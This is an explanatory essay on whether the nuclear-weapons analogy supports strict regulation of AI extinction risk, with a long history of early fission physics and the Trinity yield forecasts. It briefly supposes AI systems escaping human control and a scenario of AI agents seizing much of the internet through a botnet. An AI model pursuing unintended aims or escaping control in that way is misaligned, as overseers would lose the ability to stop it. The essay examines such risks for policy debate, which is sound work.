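# Does the Nuclear-Weapons Analogy Hold for AI Existential Risk?

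## What does the nuclear analogy claim, and what is the objection to it?

People who warn about advanced artificial intelligence often compare it with nuclear weapons, usually to make a point about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Most people already know about the danger of nuclear war, and governments have spent eight decades building treaties and agencies to deal with it. So people who make the comparison tend to propose a policy along with the warning.

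The best-known version dates from 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI. Its signatories wanted governments and companies to treat the risk of human extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside other large-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

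The sentence is cautious. It doesn't give a probability, explain how extinction would come about, or claim that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety was bolder in the headline of its press release, which described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, drew two more parallels. He said that AI researchers should be having the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb, and that the world should put as much effort into addressing AI risk as it has put into preventing nuclear war.

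Three years later, in late September 2026, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons judged in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that this analogy had "won out" over dozens of rivals, among them electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. The analogy had been used often that month. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He proposed a speed limit on AI systems that improve AI systems and likened it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026). Around the same time, the columnist Andreas Kluth explained in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* why rival companies and states keep racing when all of them would be safer going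 slower. He compared them to J. Robert Oppenheimer's two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life.

### Two routes to an AI catastrophe

An AI catastrophe is harder to picture than a nuclear one, partly because people who fear an AI catastrophe have two quite different things in mind.

One risk is misuse, in which people use AI to do harm more effectively. For example, a group that could never have designed a new pathogen or shut down a power grid could get the missing skill from a model that does what its user asks.

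The other is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend and people can no longer stop them. This kind of disaster can happen without anyone wanting it. In one of Amodei's scenarios, a swarm of AI agents takes over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller.

The same catastrophe could result from a person misusing AI or from an AI acting on its own. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the danger of extinction, gave as examples a newly synthesized virus and a hacking spree against critical infrastructure. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* cites that answer as a sign of how vague the case for doom is. The answer leaves unclear who would be responsible, since a terrorist using a model could do both of those things and so, in principle, could a model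 alone. The distinction matters for government policy because keeping a model away from bad users doesn't stop the model itself from causing harm, and even a perfectly obedient model could be ordered to do harm. The physicist Michael Nielsen makes a similar distinction between rogue AI and the danger of the power that AI gives to people in his talk *ASI existential risk*.

### Three claims inside one comparison

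Someone who likens AI to nuclear weapons may be asserting any of three things:

- The harm claim: AI could do as much harm as nuclear weapons.
- The evidence claim: the reasons to expect that harm from AI are about as good as the reasons to fear nuclear weapons.
- The institutions claim: the treaties, inspectorates and licensing bodies that govern nuclear technology are a model for governing AI.

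The harm claim is the one people usually state. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) reports that Elon Musk has gone further, calling AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives a more careful version, in which AI resembles nuclear technology "in terms of consequences rather than physics" because both can do irreversible damage and serve peaceful and hostile ends.

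The institutions claim has many backers. Klyman and Piliero mention António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, who proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who suggested one to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, argues from consistency in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He writes that no government lets private companies build, own or sell nuclear weapons, yet companies may build AI, which one of their own chief executives puts in the same class. Sophia Hatz reviews 43 scholarly studies that draw lessons of this kind.

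This claim also has many critics, but most of them don't dispute the harm claim. Klyman and Piliero put catastrophic risk at the top of their table of similarities, yet conclude that the nuclear approach to governance will fail for AI because private firms in many countries build it and nobody can recall a model after its release. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* questions whether governments can control chips as they control bomb material. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify each other's promises, but conceded that such arrangements took decades to build. These arguments are about feasibility, so a person could accept all of them and still believe that AI will probably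 kill everyone.

Hardly anybody states the evidence claim outright, but it tends to accompany the other two. When Hendrycks compares AI researchers with nuclear scientists before the bomb, a listener may well conclude that the two groups understood what they were building about equally well. Amodei has invited the same inference with a comparison to Leo Szilard, a physicist of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Affairs article, records that comparison. But describing an outcome as bad as nuclear war does not alone give anyone a reason to expect it, because the size of a feared harm is not evidence that it will happen.

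### The objection

The objection examined here is to the evidence claim and, through it, to the institutions claim. It runs as follows:

1. The danger of nuclear weapons follows from a tested causal theory.
2. Claims of AI catastrophe have no such theory behind them.
3. Strict regulation needs such a theory.
4. So the nuclear analogy does not support strict regulation of AI.

A causal theory, in this sense, is an account of how a cause produces an effect, precise enough to predict results that people can check. It need not be entirely mathematical. The standard account of global warming qualifies, although much of the detail is uncertain, because it yields predictions that could have failed. The definition excludes explanations that would fit any outcome.

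"Strict regulation" here means that a government can stop a company from training or releasing a model, as opposed to requiring the company to publish its safety tests. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, in effect describes three levels of regulation. The first is transparency laws. The second is rules like those for aircraft, under which outside experts test each powerful model and the government may block its release. The third is harsher measures, which might follow if AI systems came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Amodei thought at the time that cars, airplanes and drugs were still the better comparison, but he wanted the government to have the power to block releases anyway. So someone can defend strict regulation without the nuclear analogy, and the conclusion in line 4 does not affect that defense.

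Premises 2 and 3 together imply that strict regulation of AI has no adequate justification, whatever AI is compared to, which is a stronger conclusion than line 4. Premise 1 explains why nuclear rules pass a test that AI rules fail. An objector who wants only to reject the analogy can therefore use a weaker premise 3, on which a causal theory is what made the *nuclear* case for strict rules a good one. An objector who wants to defeat strict AI regulation altogether needs premise 3 at full strength, though even that would not show that AI is safe.

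The closest published argument to this one is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to basing policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI, such as 10% within a few decades. They say a forecaster could persuade a skeptic of such a number in only three ways. The first is to reason from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to show how likely a new one is, but AI extinction has none. The second is to deduce the number from a reliable model of the world. If neither is possible, the forecaster can only ask for trust in personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

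The essay's example of a deduction that works is asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can then extend this relationship to collisions far larger than any on record, and separately estimate how large a collision would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. The essay argues that this is possible because an asteroid strike involves a "purely physical system", whereas the unknowns about AI concern technological progress and governance. The economist Tyler Cowen makes a similar objection when he demands that people worried about AI produce a model.

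Narayanan and Kapoor then base their policy argument on political legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, officials who impose a burdensome rule, such as a restriction on releasing AI models openly, owe the public an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch is not enough. This is close to premise 3 but milder, since it rules out policy that relies on the forecasters' numbers but allows policy with another basis.

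The asteroid example also raises a problem for premise 1. The essay presents asteroids as an exception among existential risks and warns that the method does not carry over to the others, which include nuclear war. A president's decision to order a launch, like a company's decision to release a model, is not a matter of pure physics. If the standard is a theory like the one for asteroids, covering everything from the trigger to the death toll, nuclear war may not meet it either.

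History gives a reason to doubt Premise 3. Klyman and Piliero observe that nuclear governance was a response to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If governments acted because cities had been destroyed, and the equations mattered mainly to the people who built the bombs, then the nuclear precedent is weaker evidence about the role of theory than the objection requires. This does not obviously help defenders of the analogy. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and the article that Minval Politika summarizes gives this as a reason why politicians will struggle to win lasting public support for AI controls.

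### Mechanism, occurrence and extent

Much of the confusion about who has a theory and who lacks one goes away when we split a claim of catastrophe into three parts: mechanism (how the harm comes about), occurrence (how likely the triggering events are), and extent (whether the harm reaches extinction or stops short of it).

For nuclear weapons, the mechanism starts with a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split further nuclei, and ends with blast, heat and radiation. Occurrence is the chance that somebody starts a nuclear war, whether deliberately, by accident or after misreading a radar screen. Extent is whether such a war would kill everyone or only a large part of humanity. That depends heavily on nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities could cause.

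If people misuse AI, the mechanism may be fairly ordinary (a pathogen spreads, a grid goes down), and whether a catastrophe occurs depends on how many people want to cause one and how much a model helps them. If humans lose control of AI, both the mechanism and whether a catastrophe occurs depend on how AI systems come to have aims and what they do to pursue them. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to this, since a warhead has no aims. Kluth concedes that the Cold War metaphors all describe humans handling a technology, and that they break down once AI models become actors themselves.

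People on both sides tend to neglect how severe the harm would be. Infobae quotes an estimate that Amodei's botnet would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a historic disaster but nowhere near extinction. GZERO Media's main argument against the doomsayers is that misuse and rogue systems could cause panic and deaths, but not the end of civilization. Nielsen replies in effect that the line is blurry, because a catastrophe that kills hundreds of millions could set off wars or a collapse of infrastructure and ecosystems that leads to extinction. That is possible, but it adds a causal step that anyone making the claim should also explain.

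Other writers have divided risk along similar lines. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* asks analysts to examine demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately, and holds up as a model the physicists who checked in 1942 whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, uses a formula from risk analysis,

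R = H × E × V,

where R is the risk, H the probability of the hazard, E the exposure (the value of what stands to be lost) and V the vulnerability of that value to the hazard. Occurrence corresponds to H, and extent to E and V together. Mechanism has no letter of its own, but without one nobody can say which hazard H is the probability of, or estimate V. This is more or less Benthall's complaint: the hazard on offer is "AI", a word too loose to attach a probability to.

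The formula also shows why the dispute matters so much. Benthall takes the maximum exposure to be all human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. Multiplying a number that large by almost any H above zero gives an enormous risk. People who worry about extinction can conclude that even a small chance of it justifies great expense. Skeptics answer that the same arithmetic would justify great expense against any extinction scenario whose probability nobody can show to be zero, and that H therefore needs a better basis than a guess.

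Some people extend the nuclear analogy to the less well-understood risks. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford security center CISAC, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than to the immediate effects of nuclear war. On this view, AI would be a disturbance that spreads through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. The analogy might then hold best for the nuclear effects that scientists are least sure about.

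Each premise can be true of one piece and false of another. How far premise 1 holds depends on what physicists could predict about the bomb before one exploded, how they ruled out that it would ignite the atmosphere, and which parts of nuclear danger the physics of explosions does not explain. Premise 2 depends on whether anyone has a causal theory of AI catastrophe, or at least evidence from experiments and incidents about the separate steps. Premise 3 depends on whether the lack of a theory makes a catastrophe any less likely, what nuclear regulators got from physics, and whether governments can justify strict rules without a theory.

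## What did physics predict about the bomb before one exploded?

Physicists can use a few measured numbers to calculate roughly how much energy a nuclear bomb will release. By March 1940, five years before the first bomb exploded, they had at least a guess at each of these numbers. The accuracy of their forecasts is a good test of premise 1, the claim that nuclear danger follows from a tested causal theory.

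### From one nucleus to kilotons

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as that of uranium-235, when a neutron hits it. The pieces weigh slightly less than the nucleus and the neutron did. The missing mass becomes energy, according to Einstein's formula E = mc², mostly as the motion of the two large fragments. In uranium-235, slightly less than 0.1% of the mass becomes energy, about 200 million electronvolts (MeV) per nucleus. That is millions of times what any known chemical reaction releases, according to *Piles of piles*, a history of early reactors (Reed, 2020).

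The energy in a kilogram follows by multiplication. Since 235 grams of uranium-235 contain 6.022 × 10²³ nuclei, a kilogram contains

(1,000 ÷ 235) × 6.022 × 10²³ ≈ 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei.

At 200 MeV each, the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 would release 8.2 × 10¹³ joules if they all split. A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, stated as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton of TNT releases 4.18 × 10¹² joules, so the kilogram of uranium would yield just under 20 kilotons. Part of the 200 MeV comes out too late to add to the explosion, because the fragments are radioactive and decay over hours or years. Counting only 180 MeV gives between 17 and 18 kilotons. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) uses 18.2 kilotons per kilogram for plutonium, the other bomb material.

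A bomb has to supply its own neutrons, because nobody can fire one at each of 10²⁴ nuclei. It can do so because each fission releases two or three neutrons. Whether the resulting chain reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) defines it equivalently as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. After n generations, one fission has become kⁿ fissions, so small differences in k have large effects. After a thousand generations, a million fissions fall to about 40 at k = 0.99 but grow to about 21 billion at k = 1.01.

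In a bomb, k can approach 2, so the number of fissions roughly doubles with every generation. Going from a single fission to a whole kilogram takes about 81 doublings, since 2⁸¹ is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that the neutrons in a ball of uranium-235 would multiply by 2.7 every four billionths of a second. At that speed, 81 doublings take less than a quarter of a millionth of a second, though their estimate was a few times too fast. Nearly all the energy comes from the last ten doublings. After the first 71, only about a thousandth of the kilogram has split, releasing as much energy as 20 tons of TNT.

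### Critical mass, and why most of the material is wasted

A lone kilogram of uranium-235 would not explode, because too many neutrons would escape through its surface before hitting anything. A larger ball loses a smaller share of its neutrons, because doubling the radius gives it eight times the volume to produce them but only four times the surface through which they can escape. The critical mass is the amount of material at which k reaches 1.

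The formula that the Los Alamos laboratory used from 1943 to estimate the critical radius appears in a history by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick (2021), *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. In slightly different symbols, it is

r = c × (π/√3) × √(F × T ÷ (ν − 1)).

Here F is the average distance a neutron travels before it splits a nucleus, T is the average distance before a collision absorbs it or turns it well off course, ν is the number of neutrons per fission, and c corrects for the crudeness of the method. With modern values for uranium-235 (F = 17 cm, T = 4 cm, ν = 2.57 and c = 0.74), the radius is 8.8 cm and the mass is 55 kg. Today's best computer simulation gives 46 kg. So one line of algebra gets within about 20% of the right mass if the constants are right.

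As the chain reaction heats the metal, the metal expands. The nuclei move apart, more neutrons slip out between them, and once k drops below 1 the reaction dies, however much material remains. It doesn't take much expansion. In an example from Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, an 80 kg ball of uranium-235 starts with a radius of 10 cm, and the chain reaction stops sustaining itself when the radius has reached 11 cm. The energy released before that point is approximately

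E = a × M × (R/τ)² × (√(R/r) − 1),

where M is the mass, R the starting radius, r the critical radius, τ the time in which the neutrons multiply by 2.7, and a a constant. The last bracket is zero for a ball of exactly the critical size, which is why a bomb needs a good deal more than one critical mass. And because τ enters as a square, a reaction half as fast yields a quarter of the energy.

Frisch and Peierls had this formula in 1940. Robert Serber, and then Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman, reached the same form at Los Alamos in 1943 with different values of the constant. Lestone and Rosen found no sign that the Los Alamos physicists had seen the earlier version. Maurice Pryce and Paul Dirac derived a very similar formula in Britain. When several groups independently derive the same equation, it probably reflects the physics more than anyone's assumptions.

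Getting from yield to damage takes one more rule. A blast spreads its energy through a volume of air, and volume grows as the cube of distance, so the radius at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only as the cube root of the yield:

R₂/R₁ = (W₂/W₁)^(1/3).

Doubling the reach of a blast takes about eight times the yield, as the historian Alex Wellerstein notes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2020). A 20-kiloton bomb wrecks buildings up to about 27 times as far away as a one-ton bomb does, over an area more than 700 times as large.

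### A critical mass 77 times too small

Peierls published a theory of critical mass in the fall of 1939. He put no numbers into it because physicists knew the constants only roughly, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. A uranium bomb also looked hopeless at the time, because more than 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons without sustaining a chain reaction. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts that Frisch, a refugee who had joined Peierls in Birmingham, asked what would happen if they considered only the rare isotope, uranium-235. They calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams.

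The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), written for the British government, explained why a bomb could not rely on slow neutrons. Each step of the chain reaction would take about a ten-thousandth of a second, so the uranium would fly apart after releasing little more energy than an ordinary explosive. Fast neutrons in pure uranium-235 would sustain the reaction quickly enough to release far more energy before that happened. For a 4.7 kg ball, the memorandum's formula gave 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, or about 10 kilotons, roughly a tenth of the energy that fission of the material could release. The yields of both bombs the United States dropped in 1945 were within about a factor of two of that estimate.

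Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass, 600 grams, was badly wrong. The true figure is 46 kg, 77 times as much. The error came from the fission cross-section, the effective target area of a nucleus for a neutron. Nobody had measured it for fast neutrons in pure uranium-235, so Frisch and Peierls argued that almost every collision would cause a fission and took a value of 10 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters). The modern value is about 1.2. Because their value was so large, they calculated that a neutron would travel only 2.6 cm on average before hitting a nucleus. This gave a ball with a quarter of the true radius and about a sixty-fourth of the true volume. They also assumed too low a density. They had apparently overlooked an American measurement, published in 1939, that implied a cross-section of about 0.4 barns. James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist,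 remembered it, saw that 600 grams must be too low, and set up new measurements in Liverpool.

Yet the conclusion, that a uranium-235 bomb would work and would be immensely powerful, was right. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the analysis "fundamentally sound". The large error in the cross-section did little harm because most of the argument didn't depend on its exact value. If uranium-235 releases more than two neutrons per fission and wastes few of them, some finite ball of it must be critical. If the neutrons are fast, the reaction will outrun the expansion, whether it takes a quarter of a microsecond or a whole one. The cross-section determined how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and therefore how large a factory would be needed to produce it. At 46 kg, the factory was enormous but the bomb still fitted in an aircraft. If a bomb had needed ten tonnes, the theory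 would have been just as sound, but there would have been no bomb in 1945.

In a second memorandum, written for non-physicists, Frisch and Peierls said that the critical size was the only uncertain point. A larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build, they wrote, and a small sample of separated uranium would be enough to determine it. They also predicted that one bomb would probably destroy the center of a big city and that radioactive material would kill people several miles downwind. They thought the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of using another.

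The Frisch-Peierls memorandum's estimate of 10 kilotons deserves less credit than it usually gets. The formula was good, but the estimate was close partly by luck, because it was for a bare 4.7 kg ball of uranium-235, which is a tenth of a critical mass and would not have exploded at all.

Mark Chadwick has collected the later estimates of the critical mass, all for a bare ball of pure uranium-235:

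| Date | Estimate by | Critical mass (kg) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | 0.6 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD Committee (British government) | 9 "most likely", 43 "pessimistic" |
| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 |
| February 1942 | Gregory Breit and J. Robert Oppenheimer | 5 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, at Los Alamos | 60 |
| Spring 1945 | Los Alamos, from measured constants | 66 ± 14 |
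| 1945 | Los Alamos, from experiments with nearly critical assemblies | 50.8 ± 2.5 |
| Today | Simulation | 46.4 ± 1.7 |

In November 1941, the estimated range for the critical mass spanned a factor of 50. Even so, the American committee called its conclusion "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". James Chadwick told two visiting Americans that there was a 99% chance of an explosive reaction if someone could supply pure uranium-235. Both could be confident despite this uncertainty because the conclusion held across most of the range.

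The 1943 figure was more accurate than its inputs, because Oppenheimer's cross-section was too high, his number of neutrons per fission was too low, and the two errors happened to cancel.

### The Chicago pile

The first large test of the theory came on 2 December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team had stacked about 45,000 graphite blocks and some 46 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago. Graphite slows neutrons down, and a slow neutron is so much more likely to split uranium-235 that even natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. This was not obvious from the theory alone, because it also depended on how many neutrons graphite absorbs, which had to be measured. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe had measured this and got too high a figure, and according to Reed this error turned the German program toward heavy water,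 which was hard to obtain.

Fermi's team planned a roughly spherical pile and took measurements as it built. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official report of 1945, records that these measurements showed the pile was critical before the sphere was complete. Rods coated in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction from starting. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Fermi was so certain the next rod withdrawals would start it that he sent everyone to lunch first.

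*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the fullest numbers. It is a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and it uses the pile to make a point about AI. Before having a rod pulled out another twelve inches, Fermi said that this time the radioactivity would climb without leveling off. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes until Fermi shut the pile down, a 16,384-fold (2¹⁴) increase.

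The reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were delayed. At k = 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations (1.0006^1,155 ≈ 2). In a graphite pile, most neutrons cause their next fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them did, the reaction would double about every second, too fast for a person to control comfortably with a rod. *Critical Assemblies* (2021) distinguishes prompt neutrons, which emerge within a trillionth of a second of a fission, from delayed ones. In uranium-235, about 0.65% of neutrons are delayed. They emerge seconds or even a minute after the fission, as its fragments decay, and they stretch the average generation to about a tenth of a second.

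This gives an operator time to respond as long as the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. If k exceeds 1 by more than about 0.65%, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction on their own, and it can double in a small fraction of a second. Fermi had let k exceed 1 by about a tenth of that amount.

The website describes the margin as the difference between a working reactor and one that explodes. Reed writes that a reactor cannot become a bomb, because its chain reaction is far too slow and it would melt first. They disagree mostly about the word "explodes". The Chernobyl reactor blew apart in 1986, by most accounts after passing this margin. The explosion wrecked a building rather than a city, much as Frisch and Peierls had said in 1940 of explosions driven by slow neutrons. Fermi was therefore risking a radioactive disaster in Chicago, but not an explosion on the scale of a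 bomb.

Chicago Pile-1 confirmed that the neutron multiplication factor, k, behaved as theory predicted and that delayed neutrons made the reaction controllable. It was weaker evidence about bombs because they use fast, prompt neutrons. Los Alamos did not have enough enriched uranium to test a chain reaction on prompt neutrons alone until early 1945.

### Forecasts for Trinity

By then the laboratory was working on two designs. In the simpler one, a gun fires one piece of uranium-235 into another. Los Alamos had planned a plutonium gun as well, but in 1944 Emilio Segrè's measurements showed that its plutonium contained an isotope, plutonium-240, that gives off neutrons by itself. In a gun, these neutrons would start the chain reaction before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little yield. The Frisch-Peierls memorandum had described this kind of failure.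 The alternative was implosion, in which a shell of ordinary explosive squeezes a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to be supercritical.

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr 2021) explains why the laboratory treated the two designs so differently. The laboratory tested every component of the uranium gun and measured how close its pieces came to criticality, but no one had exploded such a bomb before the Air Force dropped one on Hiroshima. It was the only one the government had, so I take its willingness to use it without a full test as a strong sign of confidence in the theory. The predicted yield was around 15 kilotons, and the actual yield was about the same.

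Physicists at Los Alamos were less confident about implosion. Thirty-two detonators had to fire almost simultaneously, and the explosive had to squeeze the plutonium evenly from all sides. The theory of chain reactions was little help in predicting how well this would work, so Los Alamos tested an implosion bomb, code-named Trinity, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

Physics set an upper limit on the yield. The core held about 6 kg of plutonium, which at 18.2 kilotons per kilogram could release at most about 109 kilotons. People could only guess how far below that limit the yield would fall. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* reports that six days before the test, the estimate of the most probable yield was 4,000 tons. The staff had planned the experiments for yields of 100 to 10,000 tons and the safety measures for up to 20,000.

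The scientists also ran a betting pool on the bomb's yield. Edward Teller chose about 45,000 tons, and Oppenheimer reputedly 200. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*, George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives division, recalls betting on about 1,000 because he had no faith in the physicists' calculations. James Conant, one of the project's senior overseers, had 4,400 in mind, according to his *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range*, published by the National Security Archive. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000 tons, which he chose only because the low numbers were taken by the time he entered.

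Fermi made the quickest measurement by dropping scraps of paper as the blast wave passed and seeing how far they moved. He estimated a yield of 10 kilotons, which *Fermi at Trinity* (2021) treats as a lower bound, good enough to show that the bomb had worked. The first chemical analysis of the debris gave about 18 kilotons, and the US government later settled on 21, four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted, according to a history from OSTI, the Department of Energy's technical information office.

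Trinity's yield is still slightly uncertain because it is hard to find debris that contains plutonium and fission products in the proportions the explosion left. Selby and colleagues got around this by measuring the stable atoms into which short-lived fission products had decayed in 13 pieces of trinitite, the glass that the fireball made from desert sand. They found a yield of 24.8 ± 2 kilotons. *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon, 2026) reports 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons for the plutonium core alone, based on a simpler method applied to four pieces. It cites an earlier estimate that the core supplied 14.5 of the official 21 kilotons and the uranium casing around it supplied the rest. On that estimate, about 13% of the plutonium split.

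So the official forecast was too low by a factor of five or six, and the newest full measurement exceeds even the yield that safety planners had allowed for. (Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954, exceeded its forecast by a factor of three.) The error in blast radius was smaller, since by the cube-root rule six times the yield gives only 1.8 times the radius. Even at 4 kilotons, each kilogram of plutonium in the bomb would have released as much energy as more than 600 tons of TNT. The theory predicted what kind of weapon this was much more reliably than how well a particular device would perform.

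### What a warning in 1933 would have rested on

None of these calculations was possible in 1933. In September of that year Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine" because splitting them consumed far more energy than it released. Experimenters could already break up light nuclei by firing particles at them, but most of the particles missed.

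Leo Szilard, then living in London, read about the speech and saw a way around the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump would sustain a chain reaction. *The atomic bomb* (2026) credits Szilard with this concept, which is essentially the condition that k must exceed 1. But Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved this way, and an early candidate, beryllium, turned out not to.

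The answer came by accident five years later, in December 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, this was startling because earlier experiments of the kind had produced elements within one or two units of uranium's mass, and barium was about 98 units lighter. The nucleus had split, and within weeks physicists confirmed that splitting released spare neutrons. About a year after that, Frisch and Peierls calculated their critical mass.

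If Szilard had announced in the fall of 1933 that a single bomb might soon destroy a city, part of his case would have been solid. Radioactivity had shown that nuclei hold enormous amounts of energy, and the arithmetic of exponential growth was indisputable. But his case also required a substance in which each reaction could trigger more than one other on average, and he had no evidence that such a substance existed. He could not have said what it was, how much of it a bomb would take or when a bomb might be possible. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody knew concentrating fissile uranium was important until after the discovery of fission, less than seven years before the first explosion.

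By the definition of a causal theory used here, Szilard had only the outline of one. Its only prediction was conditional: a chain reaction was possible if such an element existed. Still, this meant experimenters knew what to look for. They could expose one element after another to neutrons and count how many came out.

Szilard was right and Rutherford was wrong, but one case doesn't tell us how often arguments like Szilard's succeed, or whether people should generally heed them. Szilard would have had the same reasons in a world where no element released enough neutrons, and there his warning would have been a false alarm. Rutherford's mistake was to treat good evidence that the known reactions could not yield useful power as evidence about reactions that nobody had yet found.

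## How did physicists rule out that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, about eight theoretical physicists met in Berkeley to check whether an atomic bomb would work. They soon agreed that it would. Serber (1992) recalls in *The Los Alamos Primer* that everyone then wanted to talk about something more interesting, Edward Teller's idea for a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released still more energy.

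Teller then asked what the same heat would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei also release energy when they fuse. If the first reactions heated the neighboring air enough to make it fuse too, fusion might spread through the whole atmosphere and kill everyone.

This may have been the first time scientists calculated whether a new technology would cause human extinction, and some skeptics now want warnings about AI to meet the same standard. The physicists could do the calculation because Teller had specified the fuel, the reaction and the way the fire would spread, and they could put numbers on each.

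### Energy gained and energy lost

The fullest surviving version of the calculation is Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946. They looked for an ignition temperature, at which burning nitrogen would produce energy as fast as the hot air lost it. If there is no such temperature, the burning dies out wherever it starts, much as a chain reaction does when k is below 1.

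The energy gained per second, for each nitrogen nucleus in the hot air, is

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × Q.

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimeter of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. σ is the cross-section (target area), v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the angle brackets mean an average over all collisions. Q is the energy one fusion releases. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

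Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen hitting nitrogen. The three physicists dealt with this by exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure:

- They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, which makes σ about 2 barns.
- Nuclei repel each other, so slow ones rarely touch. In one version of the calculation they ignored this and used 2 barns at every speed. In the other they used George Gamow's formula for the small chance that slow nuclei get through the repulsion anyway.
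- They gave every fusion the energy of the most productive likely reaction, which makes magnesium and a helium nucleus and releases 17.7 MeV.
- They assumed that all this energy goes first to other nuclei, where it can cause more fusions, and leaks to the electrons only afterwards.

They also considered other fuels. Oxygen nuclei are more stable than nitrogen nuclei and yield little energy. Hydrogen worried them more, because a bomb might raise clouds of steam over the ocean. But they found that reactions between hydrogen and nitrogen could not add much energy.

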